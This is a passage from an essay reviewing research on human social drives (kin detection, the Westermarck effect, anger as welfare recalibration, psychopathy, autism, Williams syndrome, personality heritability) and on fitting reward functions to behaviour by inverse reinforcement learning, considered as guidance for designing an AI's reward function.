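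The first cue they propose is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, which they call maternal perinatal association. Among our ancestors, a baby that your mother nursed was very probably your sibling. Younger siblings can't use this cue to recognize older ones, because they weren't alive when their older siblings were babies. They would have to rely on the second cue, which is how many years the two children lived together growing up. The brain would combine the cues into an estimate of relatedness for each person, called the kinship index. A higher index would increase both generosity and sexual aversion toward that person.

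Lieberman and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people about their siblings. To measure altruism, they asked 154 participants aged 16 to 21 how many favors they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Other participants rated or ranked their disgust at the thought of sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 acts, including sex between a brother and sister, by how wrong they seemed. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with how many years the siblings had lived together.

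| Answer | Maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism toward the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Years together mattered only when the maternal cue was absent. Altruism was high whenever the cue was present, but without it rose gradually, reaching the same level after about 14 to 18 years of living together. Years together also predicted most of the answers better than people's beliefs about whether they were related did, and predicted altruism and aversion even toward siblings whom people knew to be adopted or step-siblings.

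This is impressive for a theory that started from a problem in population genetics, but the maternal cue was measured indirectly. The researchers counted it as present if a participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother; nobody observed mothers nursing. Nearly everyone with the cue was also the older sibling, so the two groups differed in more than the cue. The similar patterns for altruism and disgust don't prove that both depend on a single kinship index, because two separate systems using the same cues could also produce them.

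Sznycer, Lieberman and colleagues repeated the altruism test with six samples from California, Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village in Dominica. The interaction between the cues appeared clearly in five samples and weakly in Argentina. It remained after they controlled for the siblings' age gap and actual relatedness. One of the California samples has exactly the same age range, average and spread as the 2007 altruism sample, so the two are probably not independent. Seeing one's father with the newborn had no detectable effect, although some of these comparisons involved very few people.

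*Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood* uses Finnish population data to link both cues to closer contact, more help and greater emotional closeness between adult siblings. The evidence on sexual aversion is less consistent. Lieberman and colleagues found that moral opposition to incest increased with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not of the same sex. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found the opposite in a small dataset.

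*Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* (Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,863 adults about actual sexual contact with siblings. Contact was less common among those who had grown up in close proximity, but this difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for other factors, including disgust and sexual interest. Because proximity is supposed to work through disgust and sexual interest, this result is only weak evidence against the theory. The maternal cue made no difference even before the controls, which is more of a problem for the theory, although much of the contact took place in childhood and the theory mainly concerns adult attraction.

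This work may be most useful to a designer for showing how one learned concept can support another. A child can use the maternal cue only if it already recognizes its mother, which it learns to do through attachment. A crude baby detector could then flag any infant that is often with her, and a predictor could learn to recognize that particular child. Nobody has shown that the brain does this, but it would let genes specify a drive to help siblings without an inborn concept of a sibling.

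### The Westermarck effect

The Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891, long before the kinship index, that growing up together prevents sexual attraction. This is hard to test in ordinary families, because siblings who grow up together also learn that incest is forbidden. Researchers have therefore looked for unrelated children who grew up like siblings.

The most famous case is the Israeli kibbutz, a collective settlement where, until the early 1980s, children of the same age usually ate, bathed and slept together in a communal house. In the 1970s Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people from kibbutzim. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) reports that only 14 of the couples came from the same peer group. The abstract of Shepher's 1971 article, which PsychTable reproduces, reports none.

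A peer group contains only a few possible partners, which could partly explain why either number looks so low. John Hartung reanalyzed the data in 1985 and found that the number of marriages within peer groups was close to the number expected given the other partners available. People also met many potential partners in the army and often married later. Not marrying someone is also poor evidence of disgust, because people marry very few of those they find attractive.

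Shor and Simchai (2009) interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system about their attraction to peers. More than half reported moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer, and almost none reported the aversion Westermarck had predicted. Many had avoided relationships because they were afraid of damaging the group. The interviews relied on memory and included no comparison with people outside the group, so growing up together could still have reduced attraction without causing aversion.

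Lieberman and Lobel (2012) surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim. Men tended to be less attracted to female peers they had spent more years with. Among women the association was the reverse of the prediction, with more years together linked to more attraction to male peers. Shor also points out that participants judged sex between siblings much more harshly than sex between peers, although they had spent more time with their peers than with their siblings.

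The kinship index can explain part of this difference, because older siblings would have had the maternal cue for their younger siblings but not for their peers. It can't explain the difference for younger siblings, who never have the cue for older ones. If aversion depends on years together, someone who slept in the children's house should feel at least as much aversion toward a peer as toward an older sibling. Researchers could test this by analyzing older and younger siblings separately in such surveys. If the younger ones also felt far more aversion toward siblings than toward peers, that would suggest they had learned a rule about siblings.

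A stronger case comes from China and Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and raised her to marry their son. Wolf, in *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos*, uses these "minor marriages" as one of three natural experiments. The marriages led to more divorce and fewer children than those between people who had grown up apart. Custom encouraged these couples to have sex, so a taboo can't easily explain the result. Resentment might explain it, since adopted daughters often had low status in the household.

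Researchers also disagree about whether the aversion depends on a sensitive period. In Lieberman and colleagues' data, the total number of years siblings lived together predicted aversion better than the age at which they began living together, which is evidence against a brief early period like the gosling's. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found that men who lacked the maternal cue showed stronger aversion if they were within about three years of their sister's age, and interpreted this as support for a sensitive period. But siblings close in age usually also spend more years together, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

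### Welfare trade-offs and anger

Kinship is only one reason to care about someone. Tooby, Cosmides and their colleagues proposed that the brain keeps a more general number for each person one knows, the welfare trade-off ratio, which sets how much that person's welfare counts relative to one's own. If Ana's ratio toward Ben is w, she will accept a cost c to give him a benefit b when

w × b > c

This looks like Hamilton's rule with w in place of r. But w can also be high because Ben is a valuable friend, or because he could hurt Ana if she ignored his interests. Tooby and colleagues therefore distinguish the weight people give to someone's welfare when that person is watching from the weight they give it when nobody will find out. Someone designing a compassionate machine would want to copy the second weight.

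Researchers measure the ratio by offering people choices. If Ana would give up $20 for Ben to receive $50, but would not give up $30, her ratio toward him is between 0.4 and 0.6. Andrew Delton and his colleagues found that people who make many such choices are usually quite consistent about where they switch from giving up money to keeping it, and that they give a friend more weight than an acquaintance. A ratio therefore summarizes the choices well, but this isn't evidence that the brain stores one, since a person following a learned rule about fairness could be just as consistent.

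The recalibration theory of anger builds on this idea. Aaron Sell, Tooby and Cosmides propose that anger is triggered by signs that someone gives your welfare too little weight, and that its function is to make them give it more. Suppose Ben knowingly gains $10 by doing something that costs Ana $50. By the formula, he would do this only if his ratio toward her were below 10/50, or 0.2. If he gained $40 instead, she could conclude only that his ratio was below 0.8. If Ana expects a ratio of 0.5, the first act should make her angry, but the second need not. If angry, she may threaten Ben or stop cooperating with him until he treats her better.

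The theory therefore predicts more anger when the harm to the victim is larger, and less anger when the offender gained more from the act. Anger should also be weaker if Ben didn't know whom he was harming, because his act is then not evidence of how much he values Ana. In *The Grammar of Anger* (2017), Sell and colleagues report 23 experiments in six cultures, including the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon. People's judgments about when someone would be angry fitted all three predictions. The prediction about the offender's gain is the most informative, because if anger were a reaction to unequal outcomes, a larger gain should increase it.

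In an earlier (2009) study, Sell, Tooby and Cosmides found that physically stronger men got angry more easily and felt entitled to better treatment, as did women who considered themselves attractive. They had predicted this because such people can more easily harm others or withhold what others want, so they can bargain for a higher ratio. But a strong boy could also learn to get angry often if it gets him his way. The experiments in six cultures have a similar limitation, since people everywhere might learn from experience what makes others angry.

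The theory gives an unusually complete specification of the trigger and what modulates it, but it is much less clear about how anger connects to reward or how the brain obtains the numbers. To calculate Ben's ratio, Ana has to understand what he gained, what she lost and what he knew. The formula doesn't explain how an inborn circuit could get this information, the same problem that Rita's remark raised.

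### Adaptive storytelling and the matching problem

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the best-known criticism of this kind of reasoning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Any dome supported by rounded arches has spandrels, the tapering spaces between the arches. In St. Mark's in Venice, the mosaics in these spaces fit so well that the spaces seem designed for them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists assume selection shaped each trait for some use, invent that use, and invent another if the first turns out to be wrong. The wish for admiration could also be a spandrel, a by-product of general learning.

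One reply is that a good evolutionary hypothesis makes predictions that could fail. The story that we love the people we grow up with is easy to make up, but it does not predict that the years you live with a sibling will matter much less if you saw your mother with them as a newborn. Lieberman and colleagues predicted this, and the altruism data fit the prediction. This makes their description of the drive more credible. It is weaker evidence about where the drive came from, because we can't rerun human history to see what else would have produced the same pattern.

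The philosopher Subrena Smith argues that such evidence can never be enough. In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020), she says that evolutionary psychologists must show that a mechanism in modern minds corresponds to one that selection favored in our ancestors, descends from it and still has the same function. She calls this the matching problem and thinks evolutionary psychology has no way to solve it. She points out that minds leave no fossils and that learning can produce complex abilities that selection never favored, such as reading.

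ProSocial World's reply, *Is evolutionary psychology impossible*, accepts most of Smith's premises but points out that she finds it highly plausible that the eye-blink reflex evolved to protect the eye. One of her reasons is that all groups of mammals have the reflex. If comparison with other species can solve the matching problem for blinking, it could also solve it for attachment or maternal care. Why Evolution Is True's *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020) also calls her standard too strict, and suggests combining comparisons between primates with tests of whether a trait affects the number of offspring.

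These replies work best for drives that humans share with other animals. Belding's ground squirrels that grow up together are less aggressive toward each other as adults, whether or not they are related, so time together plausibly also affects how humans treat siblings. The ProSocial World reply concedes that traits found only in humans are harder cases. It suggests that genetic data may eventually help, and that an evolutionary hypothesis can still be preferable if it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The matching problem is most serious for pride or the wish to be admired by strangers, which may have no clear equivalent in other animals.

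A designer can ignore the problem when there is good evidence of what a drive does now. If the two sibling cues affect generosity in the way the surveys suggest, a machine could use them however they evolved. The problem matters when the evolutionary story is the main reason for believing that a drive exists.

### Inborn concepts or learning from scratch

Many evolutionary psychologists think the mind contains numerous specialized mechanisms, each with inborn knowledge about a problem such as choosing a mate or detecting cheaters. They argue that a general learner would face too many possibilities and get too little feedback. For example, a person can't learn by trial and error which relatives to avoid having children with. On this view, it is no more surprising for genes to specify a drive for high status than to specify an eye.

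Byrnes rejects this because he thinks the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, which would make status far too abstract to be an innate goal. He compares building in such a goal to editing an image classifier's training code so that the trained classifier will be confused about the shape of one brand of car tire. No line of the code could be changed to do this, because the classifier learns about tires from outside data and the code contains nothing about them. For the same reason, he doubts that evolution could have made people specifically ignorant of their own selfish motives, as some theories of self-deception require.

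In his account, people seek status because of a less specific drive that responds to other people's feelings about oneself, and that also produces the desire for credit and the wish to follow social norms. He points out that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to despise them for it, which would be odd if status were the goal. A defender of an inborn status drive could reply that such people care about the opinion of a smaller group, or that another drive is stronger at that moment.

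The classifier analogy is persuasive if genes supply only a learning algorithm, but whether they do is in dispute. Chicks have an inborn preference for heads, and a brain might also have inborn structure for somewhat more abstract things, such as who gives way to whom in a conflict. Neither evidence that children learn a great deal about status nor evidence that they notice it early would settle whether such structure exists. The two sides also agree more than they appear to. Lieberman and colleagues need genes to specify cues, and Byrnes allows simple inborn detectors. They disagree most about quantities like the welfare trade-off ratio, for which nobody has identified a simple cue.

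If the evolutionary psychologists are right, a designer could take formulas such as w × b > c fairly literally as descriptions of how the brain works. But the designer would have to copy more than the reward function, because the genes would also supply concepts of kin, exchange and status. The machine would need these concepts built in, or equivalents provided some other way. If it had the right rewards but learned everything else from scratch, it might never connect those rewards to the right things.

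If Byrnes is right, the formulas describe what a drive and an upbringing produce together. A designer should therefore look for the simpler signals that produce this result, instead of programming in a penalty for low status. This also makes it harder to select only the good drives. Byrnes would like an AI to want approval but not seek status, but if both come from the same reward, a designer can't remove one directly. They would have to change the reward or the experiences that shape it, then test whether the AI still cared what people thought of it.

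## Psychiatric, neurological and genetic conditions as natural experiments

Medical evidence can sometimes settle whether two social drives come from the same reward, which evolutionary theory can't do. If a drive is weak or missing in some people while their other drives work normally, it is probably a separate part of the reward function. For example, if the wish for approval and the wish for status come from the same reward, nobody should be born with only one of them.

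A single condition that weakens compassion and spares hunger doesn't show that the two depend on different mechanisms, because compassion may simply be more fragile. The evidence is much stronger when a second condition has the opposite effect. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less than other boys about people they might hurt, but could work out what someone else was thinking. The autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking, but cared about victims as much as other boys did. Caring about people and understanding them therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms. Only caring is plausibly part of the reward function, since understanding people is part of what the brain learns about the world.

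People born with a condition also have years to learn to compensate for it. In the identical twins AM and BG, a rare genetic disease destroyed much of the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The amygdala is important for fear, and Becker and colleagues found in 2012 that BG was poor at recognizing frightened faces but AM was not. AM's cortex responded unusually strongly to these faces, so she may have learned to recognize them without relying on the amygdala. A researcher who had tested only AM might have concluded that the amygdala doesn't matter for this task.

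A diagnosis can also cover people who differ in important ways. The standard test for psychopathy is Robert Hare's checklist. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* describes how it scores a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 characteristics. The maximum is 40, and researchers often use 30 as the threshold. Two people can both score 30 with only ten characteristics in common.

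### Psychopathy and other people's distress

About 1 percent of people meet the criteria for psychopathy, which include callousness, superficial charm, lack of remorse and poor control of behavior. In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair proposed that people with psychopathy lack a working violence inhibition mechanism. He took the idea from the ethologists Lorenz and Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, who had described animals that stop attacking when their opponent submits, as when a losing dog bares its throat. Some submission signals have no obvious connection to their meaning. *Submission signals in animal groups* gives changes in body color as an example.

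In Blair's model, the human equivalents are a sad or frightened face and the sight and sound of crying. These cues produce an unpleasant state and a tendency to withdraw, which interrupts the aggression. The aggressor also learns from this. A child who hits another child and sees the victim cry feels bad, and comes to feel bad at the thought of hitting.

Blair argues in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* that a victim's distress teaches this lesson better than physical punishment. A smack seldom comes at the moment of the offense, and it comes only when someone willing to use force is around. The parent is the best predictor of the smack, so the child learns to fear the parent. The victim's distress comes immediately and nearly every time, so the child links it to the act.

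This is one of the more complete specifications of a human social drive. It includes a trigger that an inborn circuit could plausibly detect, the sign of the reward (negative), and a proposed answer to the symbol grounding problem. The genes need to specify only crying and frightened faces, and ordinary learning then attaches the bad feeling to hitting, stealing and eventually the word "murder".

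If the model is right, psychopaths should react weakly to distress even if they understand it. In 1997 Blair and colleagues showed slides to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners and measured how much they sweated. The psychopaths reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening and neutral pictures. *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (Blair and Morton, 1995) points out that psychopaths also do well on complex tests of understanding other minds. These findings fit a fault in the reward function better than a failure to understand others.

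### Moral and conventional rules

A less obvious prediction of the model is that psychopaths should treat moral rules as mere conventions. From the age of about three and a half, children distinguish moral rules, which protect victims, from conventional rules, which keep social life orderly. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. The prediction follows if children learn this difference from victims' distress.

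Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in 1995. The psychopaths failed to distinguish moral from conventional rules, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that they tended to say no transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it. Blair suggested that they wanted to show they had reformed. This is plausible for people in secure hospitals, but if so, we can infer little from their answers about how they see moral rules.

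In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them and asked which ones, so nobody could look good by condemning everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although some components of the score did, and so did IQ. This format mainly tests whether prisoners know how most people would sort the acts. A prisoner could sort them correctly without feeling any difference between them, so the result is stronger evidence against a lack of moral knowledge than against a missing drive.

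Studies using other moral tests mostly find that psychopathic people have this moral knowledge. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations, psychopathy accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in dilemma choices and 1 percent of the variation in moral reasoning.

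What people say they would do may be more revealing than what they judge acceptable. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues asked 102 students whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save others, and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more willing to make the sacrifice but no more likely to call it acceptable. We would expect this if the drive affects what people want, while they learn what is acceptable in other ways. But the students were only imagining their choices.

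*Beyond Trolleyology* reviews experiments that measure concern for consequences separately from concern for moral norms. People with more psychopathic traits consistently gave less weight to norms, and in several studies they also gave less weight to consequences. Their willingness to sacrifice one person to save others therefore does not show a special concern for saving lives.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* offers a possible reason for the mixed results. Across three studies, the effect of psychopathy depended on how much a judgment required people to count the victim's fear as a reason against the act. This partly supports Blair, who proposed a mechanism that responds to distress rather than rule-breaking in general.

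### How specific is the deficit?

Blair's model also predicts that people with psychopathy will have particular trouble recognizing frightened and sad faces. A 2008 meta-analysis by Abigail Marsh and Blair found that antisocial people had a larger deficit in recognizing fear than in recognizing most other expressions. But a 2006 study by Glass and Newman found no such deficit in psychopathic prisoners, and a 2012 meta-analysis by Amy Dawel and colleagues linked psychopathy to difficulty recognizing several emotions, including happiness. Such a broad difficulty would not be evidence for a circuit that responds specifically to distress.

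Mark Dadds and colleagues found in 2006 that boys with callous traits recognized fear much better when told to look at the eyes. Their detector for frightened faces may have been working without getting the right input. The innate difference could then be a weak tendency to look at eyes, which is much simpler than a drive against violence. A designer who copied Blair's mechanism into a machine but left out the tendency to look at eyes might still get a callous machine.

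Psychopaths also respond weakly to dangers unrelated to other people's distress. In experiments that count down to an electric shock, most prisoners sweat more as the shock approaches, while psychopathic prisoners start sweating later and sweat less. They are also slow to learn which actions bring punishment. These results led Blair to attribute psychopathy to a problem in the amygdala, and *The emergence of psychopathy* (2006) argued that genetic differences make punishment of all kinds less salient. If this is right, psychopathy is poor evidence for a separate drive against hurting people. Compassion might be the most impaired because most people learn it from a relatively mild punishment, seeing someone else cry.

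Blair lists three possible faults in the amygdala: weak signals from painful events, neurons that respond too little to normal signals, and neurons that respond normally but learn poorly. He considers their effects similar and doubts that researchers will soon tell them apart. A designer would still want to know which is correct. In an invented example, a typical child experiences a victim's distress as −10, and each fight halves the gap between −10 and the value the child expects from hitting. That expected value starts at 0 and falls to −5 after one fight and −7.5 after two.

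Suppose one child experiences the same distress as only −1 but learns at the normal rate. Another has the same reward function as everyone else and experiences it as −10, but each fight moves the child's expectation only 5 percent of the way toward that value. After one fight, both expect −0.5. After 50 fights, the insensitive child expects about −1 and the slow learner about −9.2. If hitting brings a toy worth 3, only the slow learner has stopped by then. Callousness that lasts into adulthood therefore fits weak sensitivity somewhat better than slow learning, unless the slow learner has too few chances to learn.

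Differences between psychopaths complicate these findings. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four components of Hare's checklist were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, so two samples with the same total scores could give opposite results. Age may matter too. SPSP's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?* reports broader abnormalities in moral reasoning among young offenders with psychopathic traits than among psychopathic adults. The adults may have matured, or they may have learned which answers sound good.

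Callousness seems to mark a distinct group among antisocial children. In a 2005 study of seven-year-old twins, Essi Viding and colleagues estimated that genes explained 81 percent of extreme antisocial behavior in children who were also callous, but only 30 percent in other children. Parenting that encourages empathy normally goes with less antisocial behavior, but research Blair cites found no such link in children with the emotional problems of psychopathy. Both findings suggest an innate difference in how these children respond to other people, though they don't show that it lies in their response to distress.

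### Autism and eye contact

Many autistic people make less eye contact than others. In 2012 Coralie Chevallier and colleagues argued that autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early in life, so they pay less attention to people and have fewer chances to learn about them. But several other reward functions would produce the same behavior. An infant will look at eyes less if they find looking at them either unrewarding or overwhelming.

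Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar argued in 2019 that autistic people who make less eye contact may not be less interested in company. Some autistic people say they look away to concentrate on what someone is saying, and many describe wanting friends. These reports come only from people able and willing to give them, and someone with a somewhat weaker social drive could still want friends. Even so, the reports are good evidence that an observer can't judge a person's interest in company from their gaze. Explanations of reduced eye contact differ in what they predict will happen when something draws a person's gaze to the eyes.

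| Explanation | Reward from eye contact | Expected response when led to the eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak social reward | Near zero | No hurry to look away |
| Over-arousal | Negative | Looks away quickly, with signs of stress |
| Looking away to concentrate | Could be normal | Looks away mainly when a task is demanding |

Jennifer Moriuchi, Ami Klin and Warren Jones (2017) tested 86 two-year-olds, 26 of them autistic. Before each video of a person, a cue drew the child's gaze to where the eyes would appear or to a place farther away. The autistic children did not look away from the eyes faster than typically developing children did. The cue also had a more lasting effect on them, increasing the time they spent looking at the eyes. Moriuchi and colleagues concluded that autistic toddlers are indifferent to eyes and do not avoid them.

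Nouchine Hadjikhani and colleagues published what seems to be the opposite result in the same year. They scanned the brains of older participants as they looked at faces, either freely or with their gaze held on the eyes. When they had to look at the eyes, autistic participants showed more activity than others in a pathway below the cortex that includes the amygdala and turns people toward faces. The difference was greatest for frightened faces. In a 2023 review by Nicole Stuart and colleagues, eight of eleven brain studies supported the avoidance explanation. But strong amygdala activity could reflect interest or effort as well as discomfort, so interpreting these studies requires evidence of how eye contact feels. In 2017, Dominic Trevisan and colleagues collected online accounts in which autistic teenagers and adults described eye contact as invasive, stressful or even painful.

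Age could reconcile the two results. A toddler who is indifferent to eyes might come to dislike them after years of adults demanding eye contact, so the aversion would be a learned value. Autistic people may also differ from each other, with some indifferent to eyes and others overwhelmed by them from the start. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the cueing experiment with the same children at ages two and twelve.

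In autism, looking at eyes seems to begin normally. In a small 2013 study, Jones and Klin followed infants from birth and found that those later diagnosed with autism looked at eyes about as much as other infants at two months, but less and less after that. The timing of this decline resembles that of a change Morton and Johnson proposed, in which a learned system for orienting to faces takes over from an inborn one. The inborn system may be intact, while whatever normally makes faces worth learning about may be weaker.

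Brain imaging gives little support to the idea that this weakness is specifically social. A 2018 meta-analysis by Caitlin Clements and colleagues found that autistic people's brains responded atypically to both social rewards and non-social ones, such as money. If the difference affects reward in general, then autism, like psychopathy, doesn't show that social drives are separate.

### Williams syndrome

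People with Williams syndrome are missing one copy of about 25 genes on chromosome 7. They usually have some intellectual disability and are often strikingly friendly, even to strangers. This could mean that they find company unusually rewarding, that they don't fear strangers, or that they have trouble holding back an impulse most people share.

Their other fears make the second explanation attractive. Many people with Williams syndrome are very anxious about things like loud noises, heights or upcoming events. Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues found in 2005 that the amygdalas of people with the syndrome responded less than other people's to threatening faces, but more to threatening scenes without people. Fear of people and fear of other things seem to be at least partly separate. This fits Byrnes's sketch of wariness, in which a detector for adult humans produces fear by default.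 If that connection were weak, a child would greet strangers happily but still be afraid of thunder.

People with an extra copy of the same stretch of chromosome tend to be socially anxious. Carolyn Mervis and colleagues reported in 2012 that separation anxiety was much more common in children with the extra copy than in children with Williams syndrome. They then varied the number of copies of one of these genes, GTF2I, in mice, and pups with extra copies called more when separated from their mothers. This is unusually good evidence that genes can increase or decrease a social response, because the genetic change is known, and losing and gaining copies have opposite effects. But the mouse calls could reflect stronger distress, a stronger attachment or just a greater tendency to call, so the experiment doesn't show which entry in the specification the gene affects.

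### Pain and panic

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt physical pain. If compassion works by reviving one's own memories of similar pain, other people's injuries should leave them unmoved. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 such people in 2006. When they watched videos of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they rated the injuries as less painful and less unpleasant to watch than other viewers did. But they recognized pain in facial expressions about as well as other people.

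In a 2009 brain imaging study, Danziger and colleagues found that people with the condition also had largely normal responses to other people's pain in the anterior insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex, two areas that are active during pain. So a person can respond to a kind of suffering they have never experienced. This fits Blair's model, because an inborn response to distressed faces doesn't depend on having felt the same pain. However, these people have felt fear, grief and nausea, and might use those feelings instead. For a designer, the result suggests that a machine may not need a sense of bodily pain to respond to people in pain, but not that a machine with no unpleasant states would respond.

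Amygdala damage can remove some kinds of fear and leave others intact. SM, the best-known person with such damage, lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to the same disease as AM and BG. Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2011 that snakes, horror films and a haunted house did not frighten her. In 2013 they asked SM, AM and BG to inhale air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which the body registers as suffocation. All three had panic attacks, compared with 3 of 12 people with healthy brains.

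Fear of snakes and fear of suffocation therefore have different triggers and depend partly on different circuits, although people use the same word for both. "Pride", "sympathy" and "attachment" might each also cover several responses with different triggers and circuits. The three patients also lacked the physical signs of anticipation that some healthy volunteers showed before inhaling the gas, so the amygdala may be necessary for learning to expect a threat but not for every inborn alarm.

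SM's case also complicates Blair's account of psychopathy. Like the boys in Dadds's experiment, she had trouble recognizing fear because she didn't look at people's eyes, and she improved when Ralph Adolphs and colleagues told her to look at the eyes. But she isn't callous or cruel. If losing the amygdala doesn't make a person a psychopath, a weak amygdala can't be the whole explanation. Blair could answer that SM learned to care about people before the disease destroyed her amygdala, in which case the timing of the damage would matter.

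### Ordinary personality

Most people have none of these conditions but still differ in how much they seek company, take offense or care what others think. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025) proposes that the brain runs on many control systems, called governors, and that personality consists largely of differences in their strength, sensitivity and set points. Someone with a strong status governor would work hard for status that someone with a weak one would hardly notice.

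Twin studies show that genes contribute to such differences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar environments, and the effects of genes simply add up, then:

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If identical twins correlate at 0.46 on a measure of sociability and fraternal twins at 0.23, the heritability is 0.46, meaning that genetic differences account for 46 percent of the variation. A 2015 meta-analysis by Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko estimated the heritability of personality at about 40 percent. Twin studies gave 47 percent, but studies of other relatives and adopted children gave 22 percent. This gap could arise because some genes matter only in combination, or because people treat identical twins more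 alike than fraternal twins.

Heritability measures differences between people, so it can't reveal a drive that everyone has at the same strength. If all people felt equal thirst, the heritability of thirst would be zero even if genes set it completely. Nettle (2006) describes a related view among early evolutionary psychologists, who gave personality a low priority because they saw individual differences as "thin films" over mechanisms that all humans share. But even small differences in a drive's strength would help someone who wants to copy the drive see what else it affects.

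Genes can also change personality without changing the reward function. They might affect how fast someone learns, or give them a face that strangers smile at, which teaches them to enjoy meeting strangers. Such learning is less likely to explain behavior that appears very early. John Constantino and colleagues reported in 2017 that how much toddlers looked at eyes and mouths correlated at 0.91 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. Genes clearly have a large effect on where toddlers look, but they could act through either a reward or a reflex.

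Byrnes wants to use the personality literature to work out what the innate drives are. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says his next project may be to explain personality by differences in the strengths of innate drives and reflexes. He thinks it isn't enough to copy "human" drives in general, because some people are helping to bring about a good future and others are making things worse. He compares the genes that adjust these drives to the source code of an AI, and an adult's motives to the trained model. He wants to learn which settings produce people who care about the truth and respect other people's wishes.

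The main difficulty is that personality questionnaires measure behavior, which usually depends on several drives. Suppose that how often people go to parties depends on their drive for company minus their fear of strangers. Ana has a company drive of 5 and a fear of 3, and Ben has a company drive of 3 and a fear of 1, so both score 2 for going to parties. A behavior that depends only on the company drive, such as phoning old friends, would distinguish them, because Ana would score 5 and Ben 3.

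Personality psychologists use factor analysis to look for hidden variables of this kind in the answers to many questions at once. But many different sets of variables fit the same data equally well. One researcher could describe Ana and Ben by their company drive and their fear, while another could use "sociability" (company minus fear) and "emotionality" (company plus fear). Both pairs predict the same parties and phone calls, just as different reward functions can predict the same choices. Extraversion and the other standard traits may therefore be mixtures of drives, even if they are highly heritable.

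One reader who had looked into the project warned Byrnes that he might find nothing, because researchers know so little about how personality relates to genes or the brain. Williams syndrome and the corresponding duplication might be a better starting point than ordinary personality, because they involve a known change in a small number of genes. If people with one, two and three copies of GTF2I differed in how readily they approach strangers but not in how often they phone old friends, this would suggest that the gene affects fear of strangers but not the drive for company.

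## Reward functions fitted to recorded behavior

Researchers have begun to use inverse reinforcement learning to fit reward functions to recordings of animal behavior. Video and tracking software can record what an animal does from moment to moment for hours, whereas a personality questionnaire reduces years of behavior to a few scores. The identifiability theorems assume an observer who knows how the animal behaves in every situation, but a recording covers only some situations, so researchers have to fill the gaps with assumptions.

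### How a fit works

A researcher first records an animal's trajectories, which are sequences of situations and the actions the animal took in them. The researcher then decides how to describe each situation and which features might be rewarding, such as being near the caregiver. The reward is usually a weighted sum of these features. The researcher also assumes a decision rule that links reward to action. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded actions most likely, and the researcher tests the result on recordings left out of the fit.

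Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, use a common decision rule called maximum entropy, on which the animal seeks reward but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. Leaving out penalties for extreme weights, the computer looks for the weights w that maximize

log-likelihood = Σₜ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − log Σₐ exp Q(sₜ, a) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the action the animal took. Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the long-term value of that action if the weights are w, meaning the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what can follow. The second term combines the values of all the actions a available to the animal, including the one it took. Subtracting it gives the logarithm of the probability of the recorded action, and Σₜ adds these logarithms over the recording.

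Suppose an infant has 100 chances to leave its caregiver and stays 90 times. With a company reward of 1, the rule predicts staying 73 percent of the time, and the log-likelihood is about −41. With a reward of 4, it is about −42, because the rule then makes each of the ten departures very unlikely. The best fit is a reward of about 2.2, which predicts staying 90 percent of the time and gives a log-likelihood of about −33.

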